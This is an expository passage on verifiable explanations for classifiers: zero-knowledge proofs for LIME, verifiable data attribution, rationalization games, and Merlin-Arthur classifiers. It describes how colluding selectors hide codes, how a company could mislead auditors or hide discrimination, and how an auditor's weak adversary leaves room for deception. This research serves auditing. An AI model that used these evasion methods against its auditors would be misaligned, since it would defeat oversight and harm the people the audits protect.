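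*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bank might want to give a misleading explanation because an applicant could use an honest one to prove discrimination in court. The bank also has simpler ways to cheat as long as its model is secret. It can explain a different model from the one that made the decision, or adjust the explanation algorithm's settings until the result looks good. Applicants could check many decisions and explanations for consistency, but a single customer rarely has more than one of each.

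### Proving that the algorithm was run

ExpProof prevents these simpler forms of cheating. The bank first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. For each decision, it sends the applicant the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that the explanation came from running a stated version of LIME on the committed model.

Fitting the linear rule inside a proof would take a lot of computation, so the proof only shows that the finished rule is nearly optimal. For this kind of fitting problem, a solution to a related "dual" problem gives a lower bound on the error of every possible rule. If the proposed rule's error is close to that bound, no other rule can be much better, regardless of how the bank found it.

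Yadav and colleagues tested several versions of LIME on two-layer neural networks, using three standard data sets about people's income and credit. Each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most about 13 kilobytes long. Weighting all variations equally, instead of favoring close ones, reduced the computation needed for proofs, and the rules still matched the model's outputs on nearby inputs about as often.

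However, a classifier with a built-in detector for artificial inputs is a single model. The bank can commit to it, run LIME correctly and give a valid proof of the misleading explanation. ExpProof guarantees that the bank followed the algorithm, so the explanations are only as hard to manipulate as LIME's. Yadav and colleagues leave explanation algorithms that resist manipulation to future work.

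### Verifying which training examples mattered

Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, study claims about the influence of training data. Suppose Anna's probability of approval depends as follows on whether the training data include two earlier customers, A and B:

| Included | Probability of approval | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 40% | 35% |
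| only A | 60% | 65% |
| only B | 50% | 55% |
| both | 90% | 85% |

Including A adds 30 percentage points on average and including B adds 20, and these averages are the attribution scores. Predictions based on them are always off by 5 points, which gives a mean squared error of 25. No other scores do better, because the effect of A and B together is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

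Suppose a company pays customers for their data in proportion to these scores, and halves all the scores to save money. The error rises to about 106. Arthur can estimate the error by retraining the model on random subsets of the data. But, as with the quality of a learned model, he also has to know the lowest possible error. A proof that the company ran its attribution program correctly would not be enough, since the program may have used unrepresentative subsets.

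Arthur can estimate the lowest error without finding the best scores, by a method due to Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues. He draws pairs of training sets. For each customer, the second set copies the first set's choice with probability ρ, and otherwise a new coin toss decides. He trains a model on each set, multiplies the two resulting probabilities of approval and averages over many pairs. In the example, the average is

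3600 + 325ρ + 25ρ².

The constant term comes from the overall mean, and the coefficient of ρ comes from the separate effects of A and B. The rest comes from interactions, which linear scores can't capture. At ρ = 1 the average is 3950, so the lowest possible error is 3950 − 3600 − 325 = 25. With more customers the formula has higher powers of ρ, but Arthur still needs only the value at ρ = 1 and the first two coefficients. He finds the coefficients by fitting a curve to the averages for a few small values of ρ.

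To get within ε of the lowest error, he has to retrain the model on the order of 1/ε³ times, however many customers there are. Karchmer and colleagues reduce this to 1/ε² with two messages:

1. Arthur sends Merlin a list of about 1/ε³ training sets, with the random seeds to use. He secretly marks about 1/ε² of them.
2. Merlin sends back all the trained models and the attribution scores.

Arthur retrains the marked models himself and rejects if any differs from Merlin's. He uses Merlin's models to estimate the lowest possible error, and trains about 1/ε² more models himself to measure the error of Merlin's scores. If the scores are clearly worse than the best possible, he rejects them. With ε = 0.1 and all constant factors set to 1, Merlin trains 1,000 models and Arthur rechecks 100. Arthur will probably catch Merlin if he falsifies many more than ten models, and fewer than that would hardly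 change the estimate. Soundness holds even if Merlin has unlimited computing power.

The protocol can greatly reduce Arthur's work, but much remains. To notice the halved scores in the example, he needs an ε of about 0.008, with probabilities written as fractions, which means around 15,000 retrainings instead of nearly two million, up to constant factors. Merlin's work also grows with the size of the data set. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained three million small image classifiers to compute scores of this kind. The protocol also requires that training with the same seed gives the same model. Graphics processors don't always ensure this, but Arthur could compare the models' outputs instead of their weights. Karchmer and colleagues prove their guarantees but report no experiments.

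The guarantee covers the scores as a whole, so an individual customer's score can still be wrong. If every customer's data enter a training set with probability 1/2, misstating one customer's effect by an amount t raises the error by t²/4. At ε = 0.01, Merlin can therefore misstate one customer's effect by 20 percentage points. In a data set with tens of thousands of people, almost everyone's effect is much smaller than that, so a company could set a single customer's score to zero without violating the guarantee. The scores also describe average effects over random subsets, which may differ from the effect of removing one person from the full data.

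### Training examples as a proof

*Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) uses a few training examples as a written proof that a label is correct. Suppose we know that a straight line separates good borrowers from bad ones when we plot their income against their savings. Three good borrowers are at the points (2, 1), (5, 3) and (2, 5), and a new applicant is at (3, 3), the average of the three. Any straight line with all three on its good side also has the applicant on that side, so he must be a good borrower. Arthur can check this without tossing coins or running the bank's model.

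With d features instead of two, d + 1 examples are enough whenever the applicant lies inside the region spanned by the good borrowers, however large the data set is. The proof needs more examples if up to b of the training labels may be wrong. For a rule with a single cut-off, such as "ill if a blood marker is at least t", one correctly labelled ill patient with a lower marker than a new patient's proves that the new patient is ill. When up to b labels may be wrong, b + 1 such patients labelled ill are enough.

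Other classes of models need much longer proofs. Suppose we know only that exactly one of n possible inputs has the label 1. To prove that a particular input is the one, Merlin has to show that all n − 1 others have the label 0, although the class has a VC dimension of only 1. Blum and colleagues show that the worst-case length depends instead on the hollow star number. This is the size of the largest set of labelled examples that no model in the class fits, but that some model fits if we drop any one example. When all labels are correct, the worst-case proof needs one example fewer than this number.

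Even a short proof may have to be drawn from an enormous data set. Let ε_x be the smallest error of any model in the class that gives the input x the wrong label. With far fewer than 1/ε_x training examples, some such model probably fits them all, and then the data contain no proof. For example, suppose the data are spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, all with the same label, and x lies halfway between the centre and the surface. A model whose boundary is a flat cut just inside x mislabels x, but it mislabels only a small part of the ball. That part is less than a millionth of the volume for d = 100, and below 10⁻⁶² of it for d = 1,000.

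The proof also assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class, which Arthur can't confirm from the examples. A larger class is more likely to contain the rule but leaves fewer inputs with a proof. If the class can fit the training data together with either label for a new input, as large neural networks often can, that input has no proof. A proof also shows only that the label is right, not why the bank's classifier chose it. The three borrowers would still prove that the label for the applicant at (3, 3) is right if the classifier had approved him because of his postcode.

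## How does a Merlin-Arthur classifier tie its decision to informative features?

One way to connect a decision to its explanation is to give the classifier only the explanation as input. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks this way in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. A selector picks a few words from a beer review, and a classifier predicts the rating from those words alone. If it correctly predicts a high rating for appearance from "ruby red-amber color", those words seem to be the reason for its prediction.

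Nobody tells the selector which words to choose. Training minimises the sum

(prediction error)² + λ₁·(number of chosen words) + λ₂·(number of switches between chosen and unchosen words),

which favours selections that are short, consist of phrases and suffice for the prediction. On reviews in which people had marked the sentences about appearance, 96% of the chosen words came from those sentences. A method based on attention weights reached 81%, and a simple linear classifier 38%. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) still describes this two-part design as the typical one.

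### A private code

The selector and the classifier are trained for the same objective, so they may develop a code that signals the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a selector that picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The classifier can then predict the label from the word's position alone. The selection is short and the prediction is correct, but the selected word doesn't explain why the text is positive or negative.

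They found signs of such a code in a model built on the 2016 design. For many reviews of a beer's appearance, the selector chose only the colour. Most of these reviews begin with a colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a good rating and others to signal a bad one. The code also worked badly on new reviews, where accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text.

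A selector choosing from ten words can make 1,024 different selections, which leaves plenty of room for such signals. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that a selector can itself classify the input and encode the class, and even its degree of certainty, in the positions it selects, so the classifier doesn't need to read the words.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of boats and islands, all of which show both sea and sky. The selector shows a patch of sea if the picture contains a boat and a patch of sky if it contains an island. Every picture for which the selector chose sea therefore contains a boat, although only half of all pictures with sea do. High accuracy guarantees only that a feature predicts the class among pictures for which the selector chose it. To serve as an explanation, the feature must predict the class among all pictures that contain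 it.

Yu and colleagues tried to prevent codes by adding a third network, which predicts the label from the words the selector leaves out. They rewarded the selector when this network did badly, so that it would not leave useful words behind. Before this change, one version of their selector left out words that predicted a beer's rating with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the chosen words. After training with the third network, accuracy fell to 73.6% for the leftover words and 85.3% for the chosen ones.

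This makes codes harder to use but does not rule them out. For example, the reviews "The film was good" and "The film was not bad" are positive, while "The film was bad" and "The film was not good" are negative. A selector could pick "good" or "bad" and add "The" whenever the review contains "not". The classifier could then work out every label. The remaining words would be "The film was" or "film was not", each of which occurs once in each class, so the third network could only guess. Yet every selection also fits one positive and one negative review, and the selector never shows the word "not". This example follows a counterexample by Wäldchen and colleagues, which shows that the accuracies of the two classifiers alone can't bound the information in the selected words.

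### A hostile selector

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, added a hostile selector instead. For each class, one selector picks words from texts that belong to the class and another picks words from texts that don't. Both try to convince the classifier that the text belongs to it. With the boats and islands, the code breaks down as follows:

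1. The helpful selector sends sea for boats and sky for islands, and the classifier learns the code.
2. The hostile selector takes a picture of a boat and sends its patch of sky. The classifier answers "island".
3. To avoid such mistakes, the classifier stops drawing conclusions from sea or sky.
4. The helpful selector can no longer use the code, so it switches to features that the hostile one can't find in the other class, such as a sail or a palm tree.

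Suppose commas occur in 90% of both good and bad reviews, while "delicious" occurs in 30% of good reviews and 5% of bad ones. If the helpful selector sends a comma whenever it can, the hostile one does the same, and the classifier can't tell which kind of review the comma came from. If the helpful selector sends "delicious", the hostile one can match it in only 5% of bad reviews. If good and bad reviews are equally common, six out of seven reviews from which the classifier receives "delicious" are then good.

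Chang and colleagues prove that the helpful selector's best strategy is to choose words that are much more common in its own class. Their proof assumes that words occur independently within each class and that the selectors choose each word without regard to the rest. Neither assumption holds for a phrase like "not bad". The result also requires optimal players, so it doesn't establish how good the selected words are if the hostile selector succeeds 5% of the time.

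### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The Merlin-Arthur classifier of Wäldchen and colleagues puts a number on this. It has three players:

- Merlin sees the whole input x and sends a part of it, the feature M(x), to convince Arthur of the correct class.
- Morgana also sees the whole input and sends a part of it, to convince Arthur of the wrong class.
- Arthur sees only one feature and doesn't know who sent it. He names one of the two classes or answers "don't know".

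Merlin and Morgana can only send features that occur in the input. In practice, the features are also limited in size, for example to a fixed number of pixels.

Arthur has to judge each feature separately, because if he saw both provers' features together, he could classify correctly even when neither was informative. Suppose each input consists of an odd and an even number that differ by 1, and the class depends on which is larger. A 3 occurs with both 2 and 4, so on its own it carries no information about the class. Merlin always shows the smaller number. If Arthur heard both provers together, as in a debate, he would always be right. If Morgana showed the other number, he would see the whole input, and if she repeated Merlin's, he would know that the missing number was larger. When he judges one number at a time, Morgana can show him the larger number, which he would mistake for the smaller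 one and so choose the wrong class.

### Information and average precision

Let c(x) be the true class of x. The entropy H(c) measures the uncertainty about the class before Arthur has seen anything, and equals 1 bit if both classes are equally common. The mutual information between the class and a feature z is the reduction in that uncertainty from learning that the input contains z:

I(c; z) = H(c) − H(c | x contains z).

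If 80% of the pictures that contain z are boats, 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so z provides 0.28 bits. This calculation uses all pictures x that contain z, not just those for which Merlin chose z, so Merlin can't increase the result by using z as a code for the class.

Merlin's average precision is the precision of the features he selects, averaged over all inputs:

Pr(M) = E_y [ Pr_x( c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y) ) ].

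To estimate it, one would draw an input y, let Merlin choose a feature, draw another input x that contains the same feature, and check whether the classes match. The average information is at least

H(c) − H_b(Pr(M)), where H_b(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

A high average precision still allows some bad features, but not many. If the average is 98%, then by Markov's inequality at least 80% of inputs get a feature with a precision of 90% or more.

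For large features, this estimate fails because no other input in the data contains exactly the same pixels. The Merlin-Arthur classifier replaces it with two error rates that anyone can count on labelled test data:

- The completeness error ε_c is the share of inputs for which Arthur does not name the correct class when Merlin sends the feature.
- The soundness error ε_s is the share of inputs for which he names the wrong class when Morgana sends it.

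For each rate, one takes the class with the worse result. "Don't know" counts as an error with Merlin but not with Morgana.

### The min-max theorem

The simpler of the two theorems assumes an ideal Morgana and an Arthur who has chosen his best strategy against her. Say that Arthur fails on x if he doesn't name the correct class after seeing Merlin's feature or names the wrong one after seeing Morgana's. For a given Merlin, let

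ε_M = min over Arthurs, max over Morganas, of Pr[Arthur fails on x].

According to the theorem, Merlin's average precision is 1 on some set D′ of inputs with total probability at least 1 − ε_M.

For the proof, take the best Arthur and let D′ contain the inputs on which he doesn't fail. Suppose two inputs x and y in D′ belonged to different classes and x contained M(y). Arthur names y's class when he sees M(y), so Morgana could send M(y) from x and make him fail on x, which contradicts x being in D′.

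Merlin's precision over all inputs can be far below 1 − ε_M.

### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a data set of 14 pictures to show this:

| Class | Seven pictures each |
|---|---|
| A | six with a single fish, one with all six fruits |
| B | six with a single fruit, one with all six fish |

Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever he can, and Arthur answers accordingly. This works for the 12 pictures with a single object. In the other two pictures, Merlin has nothing suitable to show, and Morgana can always deceive Arthur. So ε_M = 1/7, and D′ consists of the 12 pictures.

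The salmon appears in two pictures, once alone in class A and once with the other fish in class B. Its precision is therefore 50%, and it provides no information about the class. The same is true of every other fish and fruit. Knowing that a picture contains some fish would be informative, because six of the seven pictures with fish belong to class A. But Merlin shows a particular fish, and that fish would be the explanation.

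The trick works because the fish are spread over six pictures in one class and packed into a single picture in the other. Morgana can exploit all of them only in that one picture. Asymmetric feature correlation measures this imbalance. For a set of features F and a feature z in F, take only inputs that contain something from F, and let

κ_l(z, F) = Pr[an input of the other class contains z] / Pr[an input of class l contains z].

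If F is the set of all fish and l is class A, the salmon has the ratio 1 / (1/6) = 6. For any set F and class l, we can draw a random input of class l that contains something from F, take the highest ratio among its features from F, and average over all such inputs. The asymmetric feature correlation κ of the data set is the largest such average over all choices of F and l. For the 14 pictures, κ = 6.

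κ can't exceed the number of features in a single input, which is a weak limit in practice. If features are rectangular patches of a fixed size, an image has about as many of them as pixels. If any set of pixels can be a feature, an image with d pixels has 2ᵈ of them, and there are artificial data sets whose κ does grow exponentially with d. Nobody knows how to compute κ for most real data.

The third network of Yu and colleagues would also fail on the fish and fruit pictures, because 12 of them contain only one object, and selecting it leaves nothing for the network to use.

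### The bound for imperfect players

The second theorem allows all three players to be imperfect. It therefore needs to know how good Morgana is, but only in comparison with Merlin. Let F_l be the features with which Merlin convinces Arthur of class l, and look only at inputs that contain at least one of them. The relative success rate is

α = Pr[Morgana convinces Arthur of l, for inputs of the other class] / Pr[Merlin convinces Arthur of l, for inputs of class l],

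taking the smaller value over the two classes. If Merlin succeeds 90% of the time on such inputs and Morgana 45%, then α = 0.5. She doesn't have to find features that Merlin could not have found. With few columns of data, Morgana can search exhaustively. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven out of 14 columns, for example. She then never misses a convincing feature, so α is at least 1.

Let B be the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one. The theorem states that

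Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B).

When the classes are balanced (B = 1), Merlin's convincing features occur in at least a share 1 − ε_c of their own class. They occur in at most a share of roughly ε_s/α of the other class, since otherwise Morgana would have succeeded more often. For the features as a group, the ratio of inputs from the wrong class to inputs from the right class is therefore at most ε_s/(α·(1 − ε_c)). For a single feature, the ratio can be up to κ times as large on average, as the salmon example shows. Converting this ratio to a share gives the fraction in the formula. The separate ε_c term covers the inputs where Merlin fails to convince Arthur, whose features may be worthless.

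With balanced classes, the guarantees are:

| κ/α | Precision, both errors 0.1 | Information | Precision, both errors 0.01 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 bits | 0.98 | 0.86 bits |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.07 bits | 0.96 | 0.76 bits |
| 6 | 0.50 | none | 0.93 | 0.64 bits |
| 100 | none | none | 0.49 | none |

For errors of 0.1 and κ/α = 1, the fraction is 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1, which leaves 0.8. For κ/α = 6, it is 0.6/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.4, which leaves 0.5, no better than chance. The same measured errors can therefore occur with useful or worthless features, depending on κ/α, which nobody has measured.

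A loose bound does not fully explain the last row. With 100 fish and 100 fruits instead of six, Arthur is right about 99% of the time with Merlin and Morgana fools him only 1% of the time, but every feature still has a precision of 50%, close to the 49% that the theorem guarantees.

A small α can be just as harmful. Suppose each picture in class A has exactly 50 bright pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number. Each of these pictures has a counterpart in class B that contains the same 50 pixels among hundreds of other bright ones. For class A, Merlin shows the 50 pixels and Arthur adds up their values. For class B, Merlin shows any 51 bright pixels. Arthur always classifies correctly from what Merlin shows him. To fool him with a picture from class B, Morgana would have to find 50 pixels with the right sum, which is NP-hard in general, so she usually fails, even though each set of 50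 pixels occurs equally often in both classes.

Wäldchen and colleagues expect neither problem to be severe in practice. Merlin and Arthur have to learn their strategy from training data and use it on new inputs, which makes intricate codes difficult. The researchers also conjecture that if features with a high κ are hard to find, Merlin won't find them. For α, they recommend giving Morgana an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's. These are reasons to hope that κ/α is small, but no one can use them in the theorem without first quantifying them.

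Estimating error rates from test data adds some uncertainty. With 2,000 test inputs per class, the true rates may exceed the measured ones by about 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Biased test data can also make a feature look more informative than it is. In one well-known image collection, boats almost always appear on water, so water would have high precision for boats. The theorem then guarantees that an odd-looking feature is either informative or misrepresented in the data, so an auditor at least knows where to look.

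### Training the three players

During training, Arthur gives a probability to each class and to "don't know". Write A_c for the probability of the correct class and A₀ for that of "don't know". The losses are

- L_M = −ln A_c for a feature from Merlin, who tries to lower it;
- L_Mor = −ln(A_c + A₀) for a feature from Morgana, who tries to raise it;
- (1 − γ)·L_M + γ·L_Mor for Arthur, who tries to lower it.

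The weight γ sets how much Arthur's answers to Morgana count in his loss. Suppose Merlin sends the sea for every boat, and Morgana sends it for every island. If Arthur answers "boat" with probability q and "don't know" otherwise, his loss is −(1 − γ)·ln q − γ·ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 1 − γ. At γ = 0.75, he says "boat" only 25% of the time, so Merlin has an incentive to find a feature that Morgana can produce less often. If she can produce it only one twentieth as often, Arthur's best q rises to 87%.

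Wäldchen and colleagues tried two kinds of selector. One searches for the best pixels separately for each image, and the other is a neural network that learns to mark them. Training a network to play Morgana was difficult when Arthur was hard to fool, because she had no successes to learn from. Her network could then drift and react slowly when Arthur became easy to fool again. But the guarantee does not require the players to reach an equilibrium, unlike the 2021 analysis of prover-verifier games. One can stop training at any point, measure the two errors and apply the bound to the current players.

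### Hiding the real reason

An employer who hires only men would prefer an explanation that doesn't mention sex. Wäldchen and colleagues simulated this with census records. They first removed marital status and family relationship, which reveal a person's sex too easily. Arthur then had to determine whether a person was a man, and Merlin could show him one entry of the record. A penalty β discouraged Merlin from showing the entry "sex".

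| Weight on soundness | Penalty β | What Merlin showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0 | sex | Arthur discriminates successfully |
| γ = 0 | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | Arthur still discriminates, but Morgana can fool him |
| γ = 0.67 | 3.5 | sex | Arthur discriminates successfully |
| γ = 0.67 | 10 | other entries | Arthur is right in only 45% of cases |

In the second row, an applicant would be told that his education decided the outcome, when the real signal was that Merlin showed education at all. Morgana exposes this code by showing a man's working hours. In the last two rows, the team required a soundness of at least 90%, and Merlin could no longer both discriminate and hide the reason.

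For comparison, they trained a separate ordinary classifier to mislead each of six standard explanation methods. These classifiers recognised men and women with about 98% accuracy, while the explanations hardly mentioned sex. Without the sex entry, accuracy was only 75%, so the classifiers must have used it. Classifiers that mislead LIME with artificial inputs would not work here either, because Merlin and Morgana choose only from real records.

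When the team put the two removed entries back, Arthur reached 71% even with the penalty of 10 and the high weight on soundness, mostly because Merlin showed the family relationship. This is consistent with the theorem, since a person's relationship to the rest of the household is informative about sex. But it limits what an employer's high scores would prove. An auditor would see that decisions rested on family relationship, but would still have to judge whether that amounts to discrimination.

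A feature can also have high precision without causing the label. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) criticises earlier selection methods, including the one with a hostile selector, for failing to separate words with a stable connection to the label from words that merely correlate with it. Morgana can't help with this, because she can exploit a feature only if it also occurs in the other class.

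### Testing the bound on digits

To compare the bound with the actual precision, Wäldchen and colleagues needed features small enough to appear in more than one image. They used the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and trained Arthur to distinguish 2 from 4, or 6 from 9, using a limited number of pixels. They found 13 images that contained one feature Merlin chose from a 4, all of them fours, and 16 that contained one chosen from a 2, all of them twos.

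The researchers assumed that κ and 1/α were small constants. The resulting bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for large features but fell sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits and the bound is based on the worse class. The bound was also pessimistic when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana searched separately for each image, because Merlin had to generalise from the training data while Morgana could look for weaknesses directly in the test images.

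The result is consistent with the assumption about κ and α but is weak evidence for it. Telling two digits apart is easy, and the precision of a single feature is estimated from few images. Even if all 13 images that contain a feature are fours, its true precision could be as low as about 80%. The test also can't be repeated on photographs, where people would need the guarantee most, because large features don't recur in them.

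A second experiment with five digits measured how much information Merlin hid in his choice of feature. If Arthur is wrong 5% of the time, Fano's inequality, which relates errors to entropy, implies that he has at most 0.39 bits of uncertainty left about the digit. If the feature alone leaves 1.5 bits, at least 1.1 bits must have come from Merlin's choice of that feature. When Arthur and Merlin trained without Morgana, this hidden information kept the error rate low even though the features were uninformative. With Morgana, and with a soundness error below 5%, this measure of hidden information fell to zero. Arthur then made more mistakes when the features were small, because a few pixels don't identify a digit.

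### What the name borrows from MA

In the class MA, Arthur knows the whole claim, receives one message and tosses coins to check the claim. Completeness and soundness hold for every claim, and the probabilities are only over his coin tosses. In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, he sees only part of the input and normally tosses no coins, so the probabilities are over the inputs. A soundness error of 1% may mean that Morgana always fools him on one input in a hundred, and asking him again about the same input gives the same result.

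The soundness error ε_s also measures the success of only one particular Morgana. The factor 1/α in the theorem compensates for her weakness only relative to Merlin, and only if someone knows α. So when Hammond and Adam-Day match the design with MA, they mean ideal players rather than trained ones.

What counts as a true claim also differs. The product of two tables is a mathematical fact that Arthur could work out himself, given enough time, but the class of a photo comes from a label. Both theorems assume that every input has exactly one correct label, which may not hold for real data. In the census collection, 0.6% of the records match others with a different income. Merlin also receives the correct label in training, and nobody can count either error without labels.

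For a company that screens job applicants, Wäldchen and colleagues suggest using the classifier's own past decisions as labels. The guarantee then concerns the features behind those decisions, whether or not the decisions were right. An auditor would use her own Morgana and measure how often it can make Arthur reverse a decision. If the company's Merlin is much better at finding features than the auditor's Morgana, α is small, and a low soundness error guarantees little about the features.

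## Does that guarantee hold for larger models and stronger deception?

The bound on the precision of Merlin's features depends on the asymmetric feature correlation κ and Morgana's relative success rate α, and nobody has measured either on real data. Since the original work, researchers have argued that a large κ is hard to exploit, and have applied the design to photographs and language models.

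### Is a large κ hard to exploit?

In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, Wäldchen (2023) studied a Merlin and an Arthur who collude to pass an audit while exchanging features that reveal as little as possible about the class. They know which features occur in which inputs. Arthur lists the features he will accept as evidence for the class, and Merlin picks one feature for each input in the class. Arthur must accept Merlin's feature for at least a share 1 − ε_c of these inputs. At most a share ε_s of the inputs outside the class may contain a feature on Arthur's list, since a perfect Morgana would find it. Within these limits, Merlin and Arthur try to minimize the average precision.

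To see why this can be hard, take a network of 100 people with 90 friendships and turn it into a data set:

- Each person becomes an input outside the class.
- Each friendship becomes two inputs in the class, which share a good feature and a bad one.
- The good feature occurs nowhere else, so its precision is 100%.
- The bad feature also occurs in the inputs of the two friends, so its precision is 50%.

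Suppose Arthur must be right about every input in the class, and Morgana may fool him on ten of the 100 others. Merlin can then use the bad features for all friendships within one group of ten people. If some ten people are all friends with each other, that covers 45 friendships, and the average precision falls to 75%. But Merlin has to find such a group first, and finding the group of a given size with the most friendships is NP-hard.

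Even an approximate solution seems infeasible to compute. The Dense-vs-Random conjecture is, roughly, that no fast algorithm can tell a random network from one with an unusually close-knit group hidden in it. If it is true, no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a factor of mᶜ of the greatest possible loss of precision, for any c below 1/8, where m is the number of features. For a million features, m^(1/8) is about 5.6. Ignoring constants, if the best deception would reduce precision by 50 percentage points, the pair could not count on reducing it by more than about nine.

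Wäldchen also considered a pair who first decide how uninformative their features should be and then try to keep Morgana's success rate low. In this case the factor is about m^(1/4), or 32 for a million features, but the proof depends on a stronger conjecture about networks whose links join more than two people.

These results concern the worst case. They show that some data sets are hard for every fast method, but a particular data set may be easy. The fish and fruit pictures are easy, and Wäldchen and colleagues describe a more extreme example. One class contains an all-red picture, and the other contains every picture with exactly five red pixels. With 100 pixels per picture, the second class has about 75 million pictures, and κ is just as large. Merlin only has to show the five red pixels. Each set of five also occurs in the all-red picture, so its precision is 50% if all pictures are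 equally common.

Wäldchen himself raises the general objection that classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet neural networks manage it on real data. He suggests looking for an average-case result, for which the conjecture is a natural starting point because it is about random networks. Researchers would also have to find out how features are distributed in real data sets. He still concludes that Merlin's features will be "far from uninformative", but this does not follow for data sets like the red pictures.

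The conjecture also limits only people who have to search for the hidden group, so it doesn't limit whoever hid it and already knows where it is. When an audit uses a company's past decisions as labels, the company partly controls which inputs belong to which class, so it might be able to build in a deception instead of searching for one.

The hardness proof also assumes a perfect Morgana, but a real auditor's Morgana may be much weaker than the company's Merlin. If Morgana succeeds only a tenth as often as Merlin, error rates of 1% guarantee a precision of only 90%, even with κ = 1. The company can therefore benefit from making Morgana's search harder instead of improving its features.

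### Concepts instead of pixels

The first Merlin-Arthur classifiers worked on small images of digits. To handle larger images, *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) lets Merlin and Morgana choose from a list of concepts instead of pixels. A separate, ready-made network first turns the image into concept scores. For photographs, these scores measure how well the image matches each of the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases in a large collection of captions. Merlin passes 32 of the scores to Arthur.

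The tests covered two sets of computer-generated scenes (CLEVR-Hans, with three or seven classes) and three sets of photographs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet 1,000, while COCOLogic defines its classes by logical rules about what a photo contains. For comparison, the team trained an ordinary image classifier, a Merlin-Arthur classifier on pixels, and two "concept bottleneck" models, which predict the class from concept scores without any provers. Accuracy in percent was as follows, where accuracy means completeness for the two Merlin-Arthur designs:

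| Data set | Ordinary network | Linear concept model | Nonlinear concept model | Merlin-Arthur, pixels | Merlin-Arthur, concepts | Soundness, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9 | 95.4 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7 | 89.1 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 75.4 | 79.3 | 15.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 35.1 | 67.0 | 99.94 |
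| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 42.6 | 75.4 | 97.9 |

Moving to concepts clearly makes the design usable on photographs, although the pixel version had a hard task because its Merlin could show only 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-100 image. The provers probably contribute little to the lead over the concept models, because on photographs those models received a thinned-out version of the scores, while Merlin could choose from all 10,000. An Arthur who saw every score and had no provers reached 86.0% on CIFAR-100, 77.1% on ImageNet and 81.4% on COCOLogic. The game's results are between 2.6 and 10 percentage points lower.

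Training against Morgana makes Arthur harder to mislead. When she had no weight in his training, soundness fell to 38% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on ImageNet, while completeness stayed high. But high soundness alone is easy to achieve, because an Arthur who always answered "don't know" would score 100%. The pixel version reached 96.3% soundness on CIFAR-100 but only 15.3% completeness.

### Are the concepts certified?

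Turan and colleagues do not estimate κ or α, and they present the theory as motivation, not as a certificate for their results. Merlin and Morgana have the same architecture, which the researchers offer as heuristic evidence that α is not tiny. On the generated scenes, an auditor could do better by limiting Merlin to four of the 64 entries, because the 635,376 possible selections are few enough to try on each image. Merlin normally passes 12 entries, which allows 3.3 trillion selections, but with four he still reached 97.7% on CLEVR-Hans3.

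They state that κ can't exceed the number of active concepts in an input. That would be true if Merlin showed one concept at a time, but he shows many together. The red pictures are a counterexample, because κ is about 75 million even though no picture has more than 100 active concepts, counting each red pixel as one.

On photographs with many classes, the bound would guarantee no information even if κ and α were both 1. Turan and colleagues apply the two-class theorem to each class against all the others. If one image in a thousand belongs to a class, an observer starts with only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether a given image belongs to it. The theorem would guarantee some information only if the guaranteed precision exceeded 99.9%, but that precision can never exceed the completeness, which averaged 67% on ImageNet. The bound is much stronger for the three-class scenes. If the classes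 are equally common and Morgana's true success rate is zero, Merlin's features provably carry about 0.83 of the available 0.92 bits.

Any such guarantee is about scores, and no player in the game checks that a score measures the concept it is named after. If the ready-made network gives a high "metal" score to anything shiny, Merlin can show "metal" for a glazed cup. Arthur also receives the scores as numbers, so he may rely on small differences that a person reading the list of words would not see.

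Some of the explanations are nearly circular, because the list of phrases includes class names. "Crate" was among the concepts Merlin most often showed for crates, and for candles the five most frequent were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". When Merlin shows a class name, the ready-made network has practically classified the image already, for reasons that remain unknown. The researchers chose these classes as clear examples and say that the concepts are not equally meaningful for all 1,000 classes.

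### Shortcuts that Morgana cannot expose

The CLEVR-Hans scenes also allow a test of spurious correlations. In the training images, some irrelevant property goes along with a class, such as the colour grey with the cubes of one class. In the test images it does not. The team varied how many training images were free of this shortcut and measured accuracy on clean test images:

| Clean training images | Nonlinear model, 3 classes | Merlin-Arthur, 3 classes | Nonlinear model, 7 classes | Merlin-Arthur, 7 classes |
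|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.0% | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 92.7% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
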